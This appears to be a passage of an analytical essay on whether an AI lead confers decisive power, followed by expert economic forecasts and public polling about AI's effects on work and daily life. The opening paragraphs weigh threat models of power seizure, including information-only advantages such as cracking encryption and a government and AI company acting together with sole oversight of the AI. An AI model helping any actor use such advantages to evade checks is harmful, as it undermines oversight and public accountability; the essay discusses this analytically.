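One objection is that leads in AI tend not to stay secret. Spies can steal a model, employees can move to a rival, and competitors who learn that something is possible know where to look. OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes equations because of a rumour. Anthropic delayed a model partly to protect it from theft, which suggests that the company takes this risk seriously. But a stolen model is of little use to a rival without enough chips to run it.

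Another objection is that scientific knowledge takes time to turn into military force. A better missile or drone requires mines, factories and test ranges, and the factories alone take months or years to build. Rivals could watch much of this work by satellite and respond before it was complete. States with nuclear weapons could also threaten to retaliate against an opponent that was about to disarm them. If power depends on industrial output, the streets would soon look different, at least near the factories and power stations.

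This objection is much weaker against power that comes from information alone. A fast method of breaking encryption, for example, would need no factory. Futurism has reported rumours of a serious cryptographic vulnerability at a leading AI company, and a warning from Germany's cybersecurity agency that somebody may have cracked RSA, though neither is proof. A government with such a method could read other countries' messages for as long as they kept using the old encryption, and those countries might not notice.

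Being able to read messages or shut down networks is still different from being able to govern. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify asks what it would mean in practice to "take over" the internet, and the same question applies to a country. An attacker who disabled a rival's banks would still face its army, its police and millions of people who refused to obey. A company is in an even weaker position because it depends on a government for its contracts, property rights and usually electricity. The greater danger is probably a government and a company acting together, because the government already controls the police and army, and the company would have the only people able to check what the AI was doing.

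The argument also assumes that AI research accelerates that much. Naam estimates that the loop of AI improving AI is still far too weak to sustain itself, which counts against this assumption. If the acceleration is modest, a six-month lead stays worth about six months, and rivals can close it. If it is large, most people might not learn that the balance of power had changed until a government or company used its advantage.

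## What experts forecast and what the public reports

Several research groups have asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters how very capable AI would affect economic growth, jobs and working hours. Most respondents expect ordinary life to change slowly even if AI improves quickly. But the same forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI improves, and that record is as important as the forecasts themselves.

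### What economists expect if AI masters research

The most detailed of these exercises is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, and 38 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

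Respondents considered three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI working alone takes months or days to finish research that used to take years. It also outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario combines superhuman science with most of the abilities needed for broad automation. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecasts.

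| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Yearly growth, 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force in 2050, if rapid | Working hours that use generative AI in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% | 62% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% | 60% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 33% |

The expected lag between what AI can do and how much people use it is clearest in the forecasts for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could do most jobs by then, but economists estimate that people would use generative AI in only 24 percent of working hours, up from about 3 percent in 2024.

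Economists also expect labour productivity to grow by 4 percent a year around 2050 in this scenario, slightly less than the 4.2 percent calculated earlier for tenfold faster discovery without broad automation. Either they expect firms to be slow to use the discoveries, or they have not fully imagined the world the scenario describes.

Economists expect households to gain less from rapid progress than the economy as a whole. They forecast that rapid progress would make the American economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect, but would raise the median household's income by only 7 percent, to $100,000 after inflation instead of about $93,000. The AI experts forecast faster growth than the economists but a lower household income, $95,000.

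Work would change more. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or about ten million jobs, to AI. Unemployment, which excludes people who have stopped looking, would reach only 6 percent. Economists are very unsure about these forecasts. They see a one in ten chance that the share falls below 45.5 percent, a drop of more than a quarter from today's level.

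The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In late 2025 it asked about hiring at the 15 largest technology companies. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with a year's experience or less made up 7 percent of new hires, compared with 15 percent in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expects the share to stay near 7 percent until 2040, so young workers' current struggles may not be temporary.

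### A disagreement about the economy

Karger and colleagues tested whether economists disagree about how far AI will progress or about its effects. In forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for about 16 percent of the variation, while disagreement about AI progress accounts for 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. This supports Coey's view that economists and AI companies mainly disagree about weak links.

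Economists who expected little change often cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of chips and power, an ageing population and trade wars. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that the fifth of respondents who forecast the most growth by 2030 tended to expect it from scientific breakthroughs. Erdil and Barnett, by contrast, expect most of the gains to come from ordinary labour.

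The survey's design may have made the forecasts too cautious. The survey screen showed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to them. Respondents who did not follow the rapid scenario as written mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Their answers are therefore a better guide to superhuman science without capable robots than to the full scenario.

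The 14 percent figure also needs careful interpretation because respondents estimated which of the three descriptions a panel of experts would later choose as the best match, and they had no option for progress slower than the "slow" scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first LEAP report after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed the answers to a question of this kind.

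### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher saw an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation will be automated by 2098. The wording of the questions doesn't support reading the 56-year gap as a forecast that daily life will lag two generations behind the technology.

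If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so the forecast dates for the two milestones should be nearly the same. Neither date includes time for adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe the later date, for occupations, as requiring economic deployment, but the questionnaire asks when occupations will become *automatable* and tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

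People reach their answers to the two questions in different ways. The task question is about machine intelligence in the abstract. The occupation question follows questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and about which job machines will master last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. In earlier rounds, each respondent saw only one version, so nobody had to reconcile the two. Some people may also think a job includes things that no list of tasks captures, such as taking responsibility when a patient dies. The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large.

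The gap therefore mainly shows how much the wording matters, and is weak evidence about diffusion. Changes in answers to the same question are more informative. The forecast date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

Even the newest answers date from December 2024, almost two years before the Riemann proof. Only about 10 percent of the researchers invited replied, which left 1,580 usable responses. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

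### A year from automated research to a changed economy

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, forecasts a much shorter delay. In it, AI automates coding in early 2027 and then the rest of AI research, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. During 2028 many people lose their jobs and converted car factories make robots, so work starts to change about a year after research does.

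The reasoning has three parts. Automated researchers improve AI so quickly that it surpasses people at everything else within months. A superintelligence can then design robots, plan factories and direct human workers, so companies don't have to work out how to use it. Governments that fear falling behind a rival waive the rules that would normally slow construction.

The argument depends most on its first part, and many forecasters doubt it. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI was to soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports medians of 20 percent for the experts and 8 percent for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They evidently thought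 that such AI would still face bottlenecks, though 18 people are too few to support firm conclusions.

Manufacturing is another difficulty. Denain and Rivière forecast that humanoid robots would still be scarce in 2030 even if car plants quickly switched to making them. A one-year delay is plausible for office work but much less so for housework or construction.

Part of the fast view should soon be testable. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that AI companies have almost finished handing over the execution of AI research, such as writing code and preparing training data, to AI. In November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still direct much of the work, so this is not yet the full automation from which *AI 2027* counts its one-year estimate. If companies also hand over the direction of research,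 and ordinary office work looks the same two years later, that estimate will have been wrong.

Outsiders may not know when superhuman science begins. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. Daily life could then stay the same partly because the public had no access to the systems that would change it.

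### Poor forecasts of AI, untested forecasts of society

LEAP's experts have underestimated AI's abilities. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post points out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model needed five correct answers. But the institute also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

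Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. In spring 2026, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Mathematics advanced even faster. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports their forecast as a 60 percent chance by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis fourteen months after the survey closed. The forecast allowed for an early success, so it wasn't strictly wrong, but it gave little warning of how soon one would come.

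The economic forecasts are not necessarily too low by a similar amount. If economists became certain of the rapid scenario, their median forecast of growth for 2025–29 would rise only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent. A different LEAP sample considered that scenario more likely in February 2026, but its economic forecasts were hardly any higher. Economists would have to misjudge AI's effect on the economy, as well as its capabilities, to be badly wrong about growth.

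Past forecasts have often overestimated how quickly AI would change society. Hinton expected hospitals to need fewer radiologists, and Altman expected GPT-4 to disrupt business much sooner than it did. American companies, though, have so far predicted their own use of AI quite accurately. All these cases involve AI that could do only part of a job, so they may be a poor guide to AI that can do all of it. In its review of an earlier tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute says it is an open question whether people who forecast the near future well also do so over longer periods.

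In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave AI a 70 percent chance of mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040. This can be consistent with the modest growth forecasts, because American growth stayed near 2 percent a year while electricity transformed the home.

### What people say about their own lives

Change Research asked 1,741 American voters in February whether AI had made their life "noticeably different" compared with a few years earlier (*Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, 2026). Fifty-eight percent said it had, including 23 percent who called their life "very different". Thirty-four percent said it had not. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 71 percent reported a difference, compared with 47 percent of those aged 65 and over.

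In the same month, 49 percent of adults said they used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). That was up from 33 percent in 2024, although the wording of the question had changed slightly. About a quarter of adults used chatbots every day. The most common uses were looking things up and doing tasks at work, which 38 percent of employed adults reported. The survey sampled 5,119 adults and had a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points.

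More people therefore say AI has changed their life than say they use a chatbot. The two polls cover slightly different groups, but some people evidently notice AI without choosing to use it. Several of Change Research's respondents complained that search engines and email services had forced AI on them.

These answers can be right even though the time diaries hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. A woman who used to open three websites to compare washing machines may now read one AI summary. She could tell a pollster that her life is different, but a diary would show the same evening at the computer. The poll's question also names AI, which encourages people to look for its effects, and they may be thinking of news about layoffs as much as their own day.

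People can also stop noticing real changes once they get used to them. After a year of reading AI summaries, the same woman might say that nothing about her evenings has changed. Other effects are hard to see at all. A graduate doesn't know why a company never advertised a job, and a patient is unlikely to know that AI helped find a drug. The high figure among young voters suggests that they still noticed the change in early 2026, but they could stop noticing as they get used to it.

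Life satisfaction would be an even worse guide. Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast the average American's rating of their life on a ladder from 0 to 10, which was 6.72 in 2024. For 2030, the economists predicted 6.7 if AI progress is slow and 6.5 if it is rapid, a difference that would be hard to detect in a survey.

In the Change Research poll, 70 percent of Americans thought AI would make their life significantly different within five years, and 19 percent expected it to stay roughly the same. But they expected AI to take over less of their own work than AI insiders did. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports two surveys from August 2026, one of 10,980 American adults and one of 1,334 Anthropic employees. American workers expected AI to be able to do only 28 percent of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75 percent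 of theirs.

The same surveys asked whether AI would make a Nobel-level discovery before the end of 2030. Ninety-one percent of the staff expected it to, compared with 39 percent of the public, a figure that rose to 44 percent in a September survey. The staff, who are closest to the technology, therefore expect both faster science and a large change in their own jobs. They may be generalising from unusual work, since programming is the occupation AI has changed most.

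In June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021. Worry is easier to measure than change, but it does not show how much daily life has changed, because people can worry about AI before it has affected them. Pollsters would learn more about daily life by asking the same people every year how they last found a job, saw a doctor or paid a bill, without mentioning AI.
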